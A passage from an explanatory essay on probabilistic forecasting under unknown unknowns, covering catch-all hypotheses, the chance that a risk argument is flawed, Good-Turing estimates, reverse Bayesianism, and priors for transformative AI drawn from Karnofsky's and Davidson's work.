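Rescaling the numbers only partly solves the problem. Suppose an expert gives a government a 40% chance of surviving and a 60% chance of falling. She then thinks of four ways it could fall and gives each 20%, so her total is 120%. Dividing everything by 1.2 brings the total back to 100%, but her estimate that the government will fall has risen from 60% to 67%. It may have risen because she remembered something relevant, or only because she divided one outcome into four parts. To find out, she could also divide survival into four parts and see whether her estimate moves back.

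### "Something not on my list"

A simple way to leave room for unlisted possibilities is to add one more hypothesis, "something not on my list", which philosophers call the catch-all. A forecaster can give it a prior probability like any other hypothesis, but updating that probability is much harder.

Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. A forecaster can estimate this probability for a theory that makes predictions. The catch-all hypothesis contains every theory the forecaster hasn't thought of, so the probability of the evidence under it is an average over those theories, weighted by how probable each one is. Nobody can calculate this average without knowing what the theories are.

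Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will keep improving as long as companies buy more computing power, a 40% chance that progress will level off whatever they buy, and 10% to the catch-all. A tiny company then matches the best AI systems with hardly any computing power. The forecaster thinks this had a 2% chance of happening if computing power drives progress, and a 1% chance if progress is levelling off. The new probabilities depend on a number that the forecaster doesn't have:

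| Chance of this evidence under the catch-all | Computing power drives progress | Progress levels off | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 78.1% |
| 100% | 8.8% | 3.5% | 87.7% |

The right probability for the catch-all could now be 12% or 88%. The ratio between the two named hypotheses, however, is 2.5 to 1 in every row. Because such ratios don't depend on the catch-all, the philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested that scientists compare named theories only with each other. This works well for choosing between two theories, but a government deciding whether to prepare for something needs a probability, which the ratio doesn't provide.

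The forecaster can at least put an upper limit on the catch-all, because no hypothesis can make the evidence more than 100% likely. They can also treat a result that every named hypothesis made very unlikely as a reason to look for new ones, but with some care, since any sufficiently detailed result is unlikely under every hypothesis. For example, the exact score of a football match is unlikely beforehand, so its low probability alone doesn't show that forecasters have misunderstood the game.

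One guide to how much probability the catch-all should get is how often people are surprised. Slovic and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave ranges that were supposed to have a 98% chance of containing some unknown quantity. The true value should have fallen outside 2% of these ranges, but it fell outside 20% to 50% of them. A forecaster who records how often outcomes fall outside their own lists can see roughly how much more probability they should have left for unlisted possibilities.

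Records of past outcomes also help, because they include cases with causes that nobody had listed. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 dams failed while their reservoirs were first filling. They also discuss the Teton Dam, which collapsed in 1976 even though its engineers had been certain that they had solved the serious problems that came up during construction. If an engineer adds up the probabilities of every listed way a new dam could fail and gets 1 in 10,000, the difference from 1 in 300 may mean that the new dam is much safer or that the list is too short.

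### When the argument may be wrong

A calculation can give a tiny probability because its authors have overlooked a mistake in the calculation itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered a report whose authors put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. What the authors have really estimated is the chance of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. The overall probability of the catastrophe, X, is

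P(X) = P(X given sound) × P(sound) + P(X given flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the report's figure. The original calculation hardly affects the answer. If the authors had claimed one in a trillion, the result would still have been about 1 in 100,000. Ord and colleagues used 1 in 1,000 for both of the unknown numbers in their own example and got just over one in a million.

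A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite research which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Serious flaws are probably more common than that, because not every flawed paper is retracted. Even simple arithmetic goes wrong. Roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses in hospitals contain an error, although a mistake there can kill someone. Programmers used a search routine in Java's standard libraries for nine years before someone found a bug that appeared only with very large lists.

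To estimate the chance of a flaw more carefully, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is a theory of gravity. The model includes the positions and speeds of the asteroid and planets, and decisions about which planets to leave out. The calculations work out what the model implies. The theory and model don't have to be perfectly true, but they have to be accurate enough for the question. The chance that the argument is sound is then

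P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate given theory) × P(calculations correct)

If an argument's theory has a 99% chance of being sound, its model has a 99% chance of being sound given that the theory is, and its calculations have a 99% chance of being correct, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 3%. This assumes, as Ord and colleagues do, that arithmetic mistakes are independent of whether the theory and model are sound.

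The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, is an extreme case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that physicists had not published a probability that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, but that Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰. No one could be certain enough of an argument to use that number directly. Even if the chance of a flaw in the argument were one in a trillion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a trillion, the combined chance would be 10⁻²⁴, which is 10¹⁶ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰. This doesn't show that the collider was dangerous, because 10⁻²⁴ is also negligible.

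When an argument gives a moderate probability, a mistake in it could as easily make the true risk lower as higher, and a small chance of error hardly matters. But when an argument puts the chance at one in a billion, a mistake probably means the true chance is higher, because almost any other number is. When an argument puts the chance close to 100%, a mistake probably means the true chance is lower. Suppose a model gives a 99.9% chance that some technology will arrive by 2045, but there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the technology has a 30% chance of arriving by then. The overall chance is about 93%. Likewise, an expert whose argument implies a probability of zero has shown only that the probability is zero if everything the argument assumes is true.

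A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one. If two independent arguments (not two that rely on the same theory) each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million.

The method's weak point is that P(X given flawed) is usually a guess. Finding a flaw in an argument for safety mostly returns people to what they would have believed without the argument, and some flaws barely change the conclusion. A flaw isn't by itself a reason to expect disaster. If someone claims that humming a particular tune will end the world, the chance of a mistake in a physicist's rebuttal doesn't make the danger 1 in 100,000. The 1% in the example above is reasonable only for a risk that already deserved to be taken fairly seriously.

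### Kinds seen only once

In some cases, people can estimate the chance of meeting something new from how often they have met new things before. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for this in their wartime work on codes, and Good published it in 1953. If N is the number of observations, and n₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, then

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

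Suppose a builder has recorded the causes of 40 delays. Suppliers caused 14, permits 9, bad weather 7, illness 4 and theft 2. Each of the other four had a cause that occurred only once, such as a badger sett beneath the foundations. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next delay will have a cause not in the records is 4/40, or about 10%.

This works because each of the 40 recorded delays can be treated in turn as if it were the next one and compared with the other 39. Only four have a cause that none of the others share. If the next delay resembles those already recorded, the chance that its cause will be new to the builder should be about four in 40.

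The method requires all the observations, including the next one, to come independently from the same process. If the builder starts working underwater, the old records won't help much. The builder also needs a reasonably large number of observations and a consistent way of sorting the causes. Recording every illness by its medical name could split one cause that occurred four times into four that occurred once each, raising the estimate to 20%. Even when these conditions are met, the method estimates only how often new causes appear, and the next one could be another badger or an earthquake.

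Transformative technology meets few of these conditions. If we count agriculture and the Industrial Revolution as different kinds of transformation, we have seen each kind once, and the formula gives a 100% chance that the next transformation will be of a new kind. If we instead count both as new ways of obtaining energy, we have seen one kind twice, and the formula gives 0%. Both answers are worthless. The method is more useful for smaller, frequent surprises, such as the causes of accidents in power stations or the reasons a forecaster's past predictions failed.

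### When someone names a new possibility

Eventually somebody may think of one of the missing possibilities. The forecaster then learns that the list should have been longer, which philosophers and economists call growing awareness. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't cover this, because it only revises the probabilities of possibilities already on the list.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, which they called reverse Bayesianism, for revising probabilities when a new possibility appears. The old possibilities lose some probability but keep the same ratios to one another. Suppose a forecaster gives three designs for a fusion reactor a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of being the first to succeed commercially. An engineer then invents a fourth, and the forecaster gives it a 20% chance. Under the rule, the other three fall to 40%, 24% and 16%, still in the ratio 5 to 3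 to 2.

This makes sense when the new possibility doesn't affect how the old ones compare. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that it often does. For example, suppose a forecaster sees an AI system's test scores jump and gives an 80% chance that it has become better at reasoning and a 20% chance that it has not. A colleague then asks whether the test questions might have leaked into the system's training data, which had never occurred to the forecaster. A leak would explain the high scores without any improvement in reasoning. The forecaster might now reasonably give each answer 50%, so the ratio has fallen from 4:1 to 1:1, although the scores have not changed.

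Steele and Stefánsson seem right about cases like this. Reverse Bayesianism could still serve as a default when a new idea has no obvious connection to the old ones. But a forecaster should first ask whether the idea changes what the existing evidence means, because such a change may matter much more than the new idea's probability.

A catch-all can make the adjustment less abrupt. If the forecaster in the fusion example had set aside 20% for designs nobody had thought of, they could have drawn the fourth design's probability from that 20% and left the three known designs unchanged. But the invention might suggest that more designs remain to be found, in which case it would be a mistake to use up the whole 20%.

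### Unexpected obstacles and unexpected routes

Unknown unknowns can make a technology arrive earlier or later than forecast. A material may be harder to make than anyone thought, or an engineer may find a way to do without it. Forecasters often allow only for delays, adding a few years to an estimate on the grounds that something always goes wrong.

Gwern gives the example of computers built from vacuum tubes. An engineer could have correctly argued, on physical grounds, that the tubes would soon stop getting smaller. But computers kept shrinking because manufacturers switched to transistors, so a forecast that treated the limits of tubes as the limits of computers would have been wrong. The Manhattan Project also made use of having more than one possible method, pursuing several ways of producing material for a bomb in parallel.

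Some technologies have far fewer alternatives. Gwern compares two ways of producing human genomes with many chosen traits. One selects embryos over many artificial generations, which requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again. Gwern thinks there is probably only one effective procedure for that step. The other builds a genome from its chemical parts, and several methods for doing this already exist. A new obstacle is therefore much more likely to stop embryo selection than genome synthesis, even though embryo selection has a head start. Alternative methods don't help if a law of physics rules out the goal itself.

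So unless a forecaster has some reason to expect mostly obstacles or mostly shortcuts, unknown unknowns should spread the forecast out in both directions. Suppose the known possibilities give a technology a 5% chance of arriving by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 95% by 2060. The forecaster then gives a 20% weight to unlisted possibilities, with much vaguer chances of 25%, 50% and 70%:

| Arrives by | Known possibilities | Unlisted possibilities | Combined (80% known, 20% unlisted) |
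|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 5% | 25% | 9% |
| 2045 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 95% | 70% | 90% |

The median is still 2045, but the chance of arrival by 2035 has almost doubled, and the chance of arrival after 2060 has doubled from 5% to 10%. Adding five years to the forecast would instead have lowered the chance of an early arrival.

The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, is a good reason to add time to some forecasts. This bias would remain even if people had thought of everything that could go wrong, because they could still be too optimistic about how long each problem would take to solve. The usual correction moves the date later, by an amount based on how late similar projects were.

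It can be hard to tell whether a forecast has missed obstacles or routes to success. A company that promises a particular machine by a particular date has described one route, so most surprises will be obstacles. An outsider who doubts that anyone will ever build such a machine may have listed mainly obstacles, and so is more likely to have missed a route. Someone could reasonably expect each of ten companies to miss its deadline while raising their estimate of the chance that at least one company somewhere succeeds early.

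### Can anyone forecast a discovery?

Some critics think that no adjustment can rescue forecasts of this kind, because they depend on knowledge that nobody has yet. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). When critics apply it to forecasts of new technology, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The course of history depends heavily on what people discover.
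2. Nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, since knowing it would mean having discovered it already.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history where it depends on new discoveries.
4. A probability is meaningful only if the forecaster knows all the important inputs, and undiscovered knowledge is an important input.
5. So a probability for something like transformative AI is empty.

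Popper's argument covers the first three steps. He aimed it at grand theories of history, and accepted that social scientists could still predict some outcomes under certain conditions. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King make a case closer to the last two steps. They point out that nobody could have discussed the probability of the wheel's invention before anyone had thought of it, because describing the wheel well enough to do so would have meant inventing it. They think people should use numerical probabilities mainly for problems with well-defined outcomes and stable frequencies, and admit ignorance about the rest.

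The first premise is hard to dispute. Some predicted changes may mostly need money and engineering, but few people would claim to know that a transformative technology needs no further discoveries.

No one can predict the details of an idea without already having it, but people can estimate the chance that someone will solve a given problem. On the morning of 19 September 1994, Andrew Wiles was close to giving up on repairing his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when he suddenly saw how to do it. A mathematician couldn't have predicted the details of his idea, but could have used the history of similar problems and the progress so far to estimate the probability that someone would prove the theorem by 2000. Dmitri Mendeleev went further and predicted the properties of several undiscovered elements from gaps in his periodic table.

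The wheel example works because naming a wheel almost reveals how to make one. Karnofsky, however, defines transformative AI by its effect on society and leaves the design open. In the same way, someone without a wheel could have wondered whether people would ever find an easier way to move heavy stones.

The fourth premise is too demanding. An insurance company doesn't know which drivers will look at their phones next year, but it can predict the number of accidents well enough to stay in business. Suppose mathematicians solve 20 of 100 famous unsolved problems in the next decade. A forecaster who had given each problem a 20% chance would have a Brier score of 0.16, while one who had given each a 50% chance would have 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the first made better forecasts, though neither knew how to solve any of the problems.

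Forecasting tournaments provide evidence that such differences exist and that people can learn to do better. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved people's Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of geopolitical forecasting. Training could not have improved the probabilities so consistently if they had been meaningless. The result refutes the claim that nobody can usefully put numbers on human affairs, but like other tournament results, it is much weaker evidence about forecasts of inventions decades away.

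A bet can show whether someone really believes that all probabilities in technology forecasts are equally meaningless. Suppose they can bet at 100 to 1 that a commercial fusion power station will open by 2030, or at the same odds that one won't. If they believed it, they would have no reason to prefer either bet. Almost anyone who knows how long power stations take to build would prefer to bet against fusion, and so would be using a probability even if they refused to write it down.

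Popper's argument is a stronger objection to precise probabilities than to wide ranges. A forecaster may have decent reasons to put the chance of a discovery by 2050 between 1% and 90%, but no way to choose between 20% and 30%. Someone who reports 23.7% claims knowledge about the missing discoveries that nobody could have yet.

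## Where to set the starting probability of a radical claim

Anyone who puts a probability on a future invention needs a prior, and two people who agree about every piece of evidence can still reach very different probabilities if their priors were far apart. An insurer can take a prior for car accidents from past records, but a transformative technology has very few precedents, and people disagree about which events count.

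### Extraordinary claims

The maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which Carl Sagan made famous, means that a claim with a very low prior needs evidence with a very high likelihood ratio. Raising a claim to even odds takes a likelihood ratio of 9 if the prior is 10%, 999 if it is 1 in 1,000, and about a million if it is 1 in a million.

Evidence that strong can look ordinary. In a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49, each combination has a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of winning. Suppose a newspaper misprints the result 1% of the time. A misprint could produce any of almost 14 million wrong combinations, so it is very unlikely to produce the one printed. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4 billion, and the reader can be 99% sure of the result. A friend who says he has won the jackpot is much less convincing, because people who lie about lotteries tend to say they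 won the jackpot. If one losing player in 100,000 would make that claim, the odds that he is telling the truth are about 1 to 140.

A claim deserves a low prior if similar things have rarely happened. A forecaster compares the claim with a set of past cases, called its reference class. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred among those cases. Very few startups become as large as Google, so a founder needs strong evidence to predict that theirs will.

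A claim also deserves a low prior if it conflicts with a well-tested theory. In 2011, physicists in Italy reported that neutrinos sent from Geneva had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Relativity had passed a century of tests, so most other physicists expected a mistake, and the team later found a badly connected cable.

Not having heard of something is evidence against it only for people who would probably have heard of it if it were real. The North American wood frog freezes in winter, its heart stops, and in spring it thaws and hops away. Someone in Cairo who has never heard of such a frog has no reason to doubt it on that account, since they probably wouldn't have heard of it either way. A biologist who had studied North American frogs for thirty years without hearing of it would have a reason to doubt it.

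Transformative AI is unfamiliar to everyone, but it doesn't obviously conflict with any well-tested theory. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes philosophers such as John Searle who have argued that only biology can produce intelligence. Many people dispute that philosophical argument, and it hasn't passed anything like the tests relativity has. The case for a very low prior therefore has to come mainly from base rates.

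### Karnofsky's burden of proof

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky collected the reasons for heavy initial doubt and answered each. He defended estimates of a more than 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, then 15 years away, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. Many people found this too wild to take seriously, as he once had. He suspected that they usually had some simple way of looking at the claim that made it seem very unlikely, and he tried to work out what prior each way of looking at it implied.

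Karnofsky gave a 15% to 30% chance that this century is the most important in history. The counterargument that had troubled him most is based on the number of centuries. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the total is between 1,000 and 100,000, and only one of them can be the most important. The starting probability for this century is then between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and far lower if civilisation lasts for billions of years.

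He replied that this is not an average century. If our descendants will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 1,000 centuries, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one when that happens. He admitted that this was still too low by a factor of about 100. By Bayes' rule, he needed a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to reach 15%.

Karnofsky then pointed out that the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and that it can't keep growing at its present rate beyond about 80 more centuries. If the most important century must be one of these 82, the prior rises to 1.2%, and a likelihood ratio of about 14 is enough to raise it to 15%. Someone could reject that assumption, since a century of slow growth might also be decisive. But a prior based only on counting centuries is inadequate because it ignores undisputed facts.

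A second argument is that the world doesn't change that fast. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, whereas the AI that Karnofsky had in mind might make it grow by 100% a year or more. If that were coming soon, growth should already be speeding up, and in the richest countries it wasn't. Karnofsky thought the argument was reasonable and said it made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier, but he replied that growth has mostly accelerated over the longer run of history. One model from Open Philanthropy projects this acceleration forward and reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, but it fits the Industrial Revolution badly, and its author warned against reading the projection too literally.

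The field's past overoptimism about human-level AI is a reason for some caution, but not for a tiny prior, because it was one large failure rather than a long series of them. Critics say enthusiasts have always thought human-level AI was imminent, but Karnofsky cited an Open Philanthropy review which found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. The excitement of the early 1980s was more about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

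His answers to two other objections were weaker. One was that most people who say their cause has enormous stakes must be wrong. He replied that readers should compare the quality of the arguments and the trustworthiness of the people making them. That is fair, but every such person would say the same. The other objection was that no expert consensus supports him, and he replied that no field of experts studies the question. He also disclosed that four of the reports he relied on came from Open Philanthropy, where he was then co-CEO.

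Karnofsky's broadest objection was that some people presumably live in the most important century, and we should distrust any way of thinking that would reliably lead them to deny it. This is a good argument against refusing to look at evidence, but not against a low prior, which strong enough evidence can overcome.

### Seventy years without success

Karnofsky also relied on a calculation in Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) that uses almost no information about AI. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Since then, this person has learned only how much effort researchers have put in and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

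Under the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for such problems, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and at the start every value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). By 2020 there had been 64 failed years, which gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

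Davidson rejected this answer because the rule starts with a 50% chance that researchers build AGI in their first year and a 91% chance that they build it within ten years. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which is an arbitrary choice. The chance for the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

His solution was to choose a more sensible first-year chance. In the simplest version, if that chance is 1/N, then after n failed years

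chance of success next year = 1 / (N + n)

The chance of failing next year is therefore (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the chance of failing again the year after is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. When we multiply these together, almost everything cancels, which leaves

chance of success within the next m years = m / (N − 1 + n + m)

With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, 70 failed years since 1956 and ten years to go, this is 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or about 2.6%. Other starting points give:

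| First-year chance in 1956 | Yearly chance after 70 failures | Chance within the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 12.3% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 120 | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 0.9% |

Decades of failure to build AGI, which people sometimes cite to argue that it must be far off, should greatly lower the forecast of someone who started with a first-year chance of 1 in 2 but barely change that of someone who started at 1 in 1,000. Under this formula, a first-year chance of 1/N means even odds of success within N − 1 years. So someone who uses it and gets less than 1% for the next decade must have thought in 1956, before any failures, that AGI would probably take most of a millennium.

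The first-year chance therefore matters a great deal, and Davidson looked for it in four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; a cautious estimate is 1 in 300, an optimistic one 1 in 50 |
| Transformative technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 |
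| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |

Davidson considered the first class the most relevant. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but they were all successes, so he made the cautious estimate much lower than they suggest. The data on conjectures were the best, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. He called all of these arguments fairly weak. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300, and thought a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

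### Counting effort instead of years

Counting years gives 1960 as much weight as 2020, although far more people were working on AI in 2020. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI. He assumed that research in a typical field grows by 4.3% a year and that AI research was growing by about 11%. Each calendar year of AI research then contains as many trials as about two and a half years in a typical field. Seventy years of failure become 175, and the next ten years become 25:

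25 / (299 + 175 + 25) ≈ 5.0%

This is almost twice the result from counting calendar years. Faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances, but the extra failures barely change the estimate of a forecaster who started at 1 in 300. The same shortcut gives 8% for 2020 to 2036, which matches Davidson's own result. He got 4% when he counted calendar years.

Counting effort also helps with the choice of start date. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate work since 5000 BC. If every year since then counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 is only about 0.2%, whatever the first-year chance. But people made little technological progress in most of those years. When Davidson weighted each year by measures such as economic growth, the whole period before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 trials, and the estimate (starting from 1 in 300) rose to about 3%.

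His third method counted 1% increases in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system to date. By his figures, this had grown by almost 18 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020. He expected it to grow by about three more by 2036 if the largest project then spent $100 million on computing, and by about six if it spent $100 billion. To convert computing into research, he used progress on an image-recognition test, which suggested that doubling all past research was equivalent to about five doublings of computing power. With a starting probability of 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 7% at the lower spending and 13% at the higher. His central estimate from computing was higher, at 15%, mostly because he gave half the weight to versions that exclude most of the early failures by counting only from when computers had become powerful enough.

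Davidson combined the three methods and gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible. The result was an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025, mostly because fewer years would remain before 2036 rather than because of bad news about AI.

One obvious problem is that the formula makes 1957 the most likely year for AGI. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the approach useless because AI research has no clear "first trial". Davidson agreed that the model was unrealistic and tried versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements. If the chance of success in the first hundred years stays at 25%, requiring two achievements raises the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, because it moves probability from the 1950s to later decades.

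That version assumes the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. Suppose someone knows that three independent problems have remained unsolved despite attempts since 1956. Even with Laplace's optimistic rule, the chance of solving all three by 2036 is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Knowing about the state of AI can therefore matter much more than the choice between counting years and counting researchers.

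Davidson deliberately gave his isolated forecaster no knowledge of chatbots, what AI researchers expect, or how today's systems compare with people. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were far less capable than AGI. Someone who thinks current systems are close to AGI should set a probability well above his figures. Quoting 2.6% or 8% as a forecast of AGI ignores relevant evidence that we already have.

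### Which past cases count

The main dispute is about the reference class. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. These are general-purpose technologies, which eventually affect most of the economy, but only after firms and institutions have spent decades adapting to them. Fisher and Severini note that economists often put AI in this class too. Some economists also expect innovation to get harder. According to one estimate, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the same amount of progress takes more and more work.

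A "normal" technology can still change almost everything, as electricity did, so this class is a better argument against sudden transformation than against transformation in general. It also seems a better guide to AI tools that people have to install, check and supervise than to a system that meets Davidson's definition of AGI, which could do much of the adapting itself. We can't tell from the history of electricity whether anyone will build such a system soon, which is the original question.

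In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson used past jumps in economic growth as a guide to future ones. He divided history into eras of hunting, farming and industry. In each era, the economy grew roughly a hundred times faster than in the one before and became a few hundred times larger. He thought this pattern weakly suggested that a new era might begin within a century, with an economy that doubles in days.

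Farming and industry are two jumps in about 10,000 years, which gives a chance of 1 in 5,000 per year. But if an era lasts until the economy has grown a few hundredfold, the next jump could be fairly close, because the economy has already grown about a hundredfold since 1820. Davidson also counted two transformative events, but he assumed that the chance of another in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This gave him his limit of 1 in 130, almost 40 times higher than 1 in 5,000. Two events are far too few to show whether the gap between jumps should be measured in years, economic growth or technological progress. Researchers also disagree, as Karnofsky acknowledged, about whether growth has accelerated smoothly or in separate eras. If each era had its own cause, we can learn little from the earlier eras about when the next cause will appear.

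Another possible reference class is abrupt leaps in technology. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a study by AI Impacts of 37 technological trends, which found ten events that each added more to some measure of progress than another century of the previous trend would have. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, since updated) lists another 53 events that were smaller or less certain.

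The 27% rate (ten events in 37 trends) can't be applied to technologies in general, since people had suggested many of these trends because they suspected a leap. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to get a fairer figure from a separate list of 50 technologies. Twelve seemed to have made a big leap, and if a third of those survived closer study, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%. The author thought even this might be too high. An earlier AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, also put the default chance of a large leap quite low. It found the arguments that AGI would be an exception uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

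Each of these leaps was in a single measure, such as speed or size, and many changed little else. Nuclear weapons were a leap in explosive power and transformed international politics, but the *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was a leap in ship size and failed commercially. A technology can also transform society without a leap, as computer chips did through decades of steady improvement. So the study is more useful for estimating how much warning people will get than whether AI will be transformative.

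Sceptics may prefer to compare forecasts of AGI with failed prophecies. The preacher William Miller's followers, for example, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Fisher and Severini describe a more scientific example. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

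The failures of past prophets are a good reason to ignore the next one. If prophets announce great events equally often whether or not the events are coming, an announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the listener should neither raise nor lower their probability of the event. In 1939, a physicist who warned that a single bomb might soon destroy a city would have sounded much like those prophets, but the probability of such a bomb depended on the physics of uranium.

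A related objection is that Davidson's method would give too high a chance to the arrival of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone, which would turn lead into gold. He replied that these cases need different inputs. People have sought the stone for about 2,000 years, so even with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the formula gives only 10/(299 + 2,000 + 10), or 0.4%, for the next decade. The first-year chance should also be far lower, because no serious scientific field is looking for the stone and it may well be impossible. By contrast, most experts consider AGI possible in principle, and humans already show that general intelligence can exist.

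### "Outside view" and the shape of history

Forecasters often describe arguments like these as taking the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases. The inside view means forecasting from how the particular case works. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) complained that people had stretched "outside view" to cover analogies, trend extrapolation, deference to experts, corrections for bias and even a dislike of weird conclusions. He recommended naming the specific method instead.

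Kokotajlo's complaint matters because evidence for one method isn't evidence for the rest. Forecasting a new railway by comparing it with a hundred finished ones has a good record. Someone who rejects AGI because it sounds weird may also say they are using the outside view, but the record of railway comparisons doesn't support their method. Someone else can extend a trend in computing power, use the same name and reach the opposite conclusion. *Taboo “Outside View”* begins with a person who argues that we must use the outside view to understand AGI takeoff because nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, since the outside view would be far more useful if there had been many earlier cases.

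Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over AGI is mostly about how history works and only partly about the technology. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics". They find that the two groups disagree on three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress will accelerate, stay steady or stall.

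Their best example is a long quarrel between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil sees the history of technology as an exponential curve, while Modis thinks it follows an S-curve, which eventually levels off. The two curves are very hard to tell apart early on, so both men can fit the same data. Modis's approach has had its own failures. In 2005 he used an S-curve to predict that internet use would stabilise at around 72%, but in the United States it later passed 90%.

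Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof. Those who believe AGI is near have to show that machine intelligence is possible, that historical patterns will continue and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. If someone gives each of these claims a 70% chance, and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 34%.

This is a good argument against people who call AGI inevitable. It is less effective against someone who gives AGI a 10% chance, because 34% is more than enough to support that estimate. Not every such forecast needs all three assumptions either, since Davidson's calendar-year formula gives its 2.6% without assuming exponential growth. Sceptics also make assumptions about history, and a person who gives AGI a 0.1% chance this century needs very strong ones.

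Fisher and Severini are right that no one can tell from technical knowledge alone whether AI belongs with electricity or with farming. But they go too far in suggesting that the debate doesn't depend on questions with scientific answers, since researchers can test at least some of these methods on the past. Davidson proposed listing what people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century and checking how well his method would have done.

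### Using several starting points at once

A forecaster who can't decide between reference classes can give each a weight, but should then adjust the weights according to how well each class predicted the failures so far. Suppose someone in 1956 gave equal weight to first-year chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Under Davidson's formula, the chance of 70 failures in a row was 11%, 59% and 93% respectively. Bayes' rule changes the weights from a third each to about 7%, 36% and 57%. The chance of success in the next ten years is then 3.3%. With the original weights, it would have been 5.9%.

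Weighting reference classes also makes very low priors hard to defend. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that the right comparison is two jumps in 10,000 years, which implies a 0.2% chance in the next decade. The sceptic puts the other 10% on a class that implies 5.6%. The weighted average is 0.74%, and about three-quarters of it comes from the class the sceptic thinks is probably wrong. To stay near 0.2%, the sceptic would have to be almost certain that the first class is right.

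## How trends, chains of steps and models move the estimate

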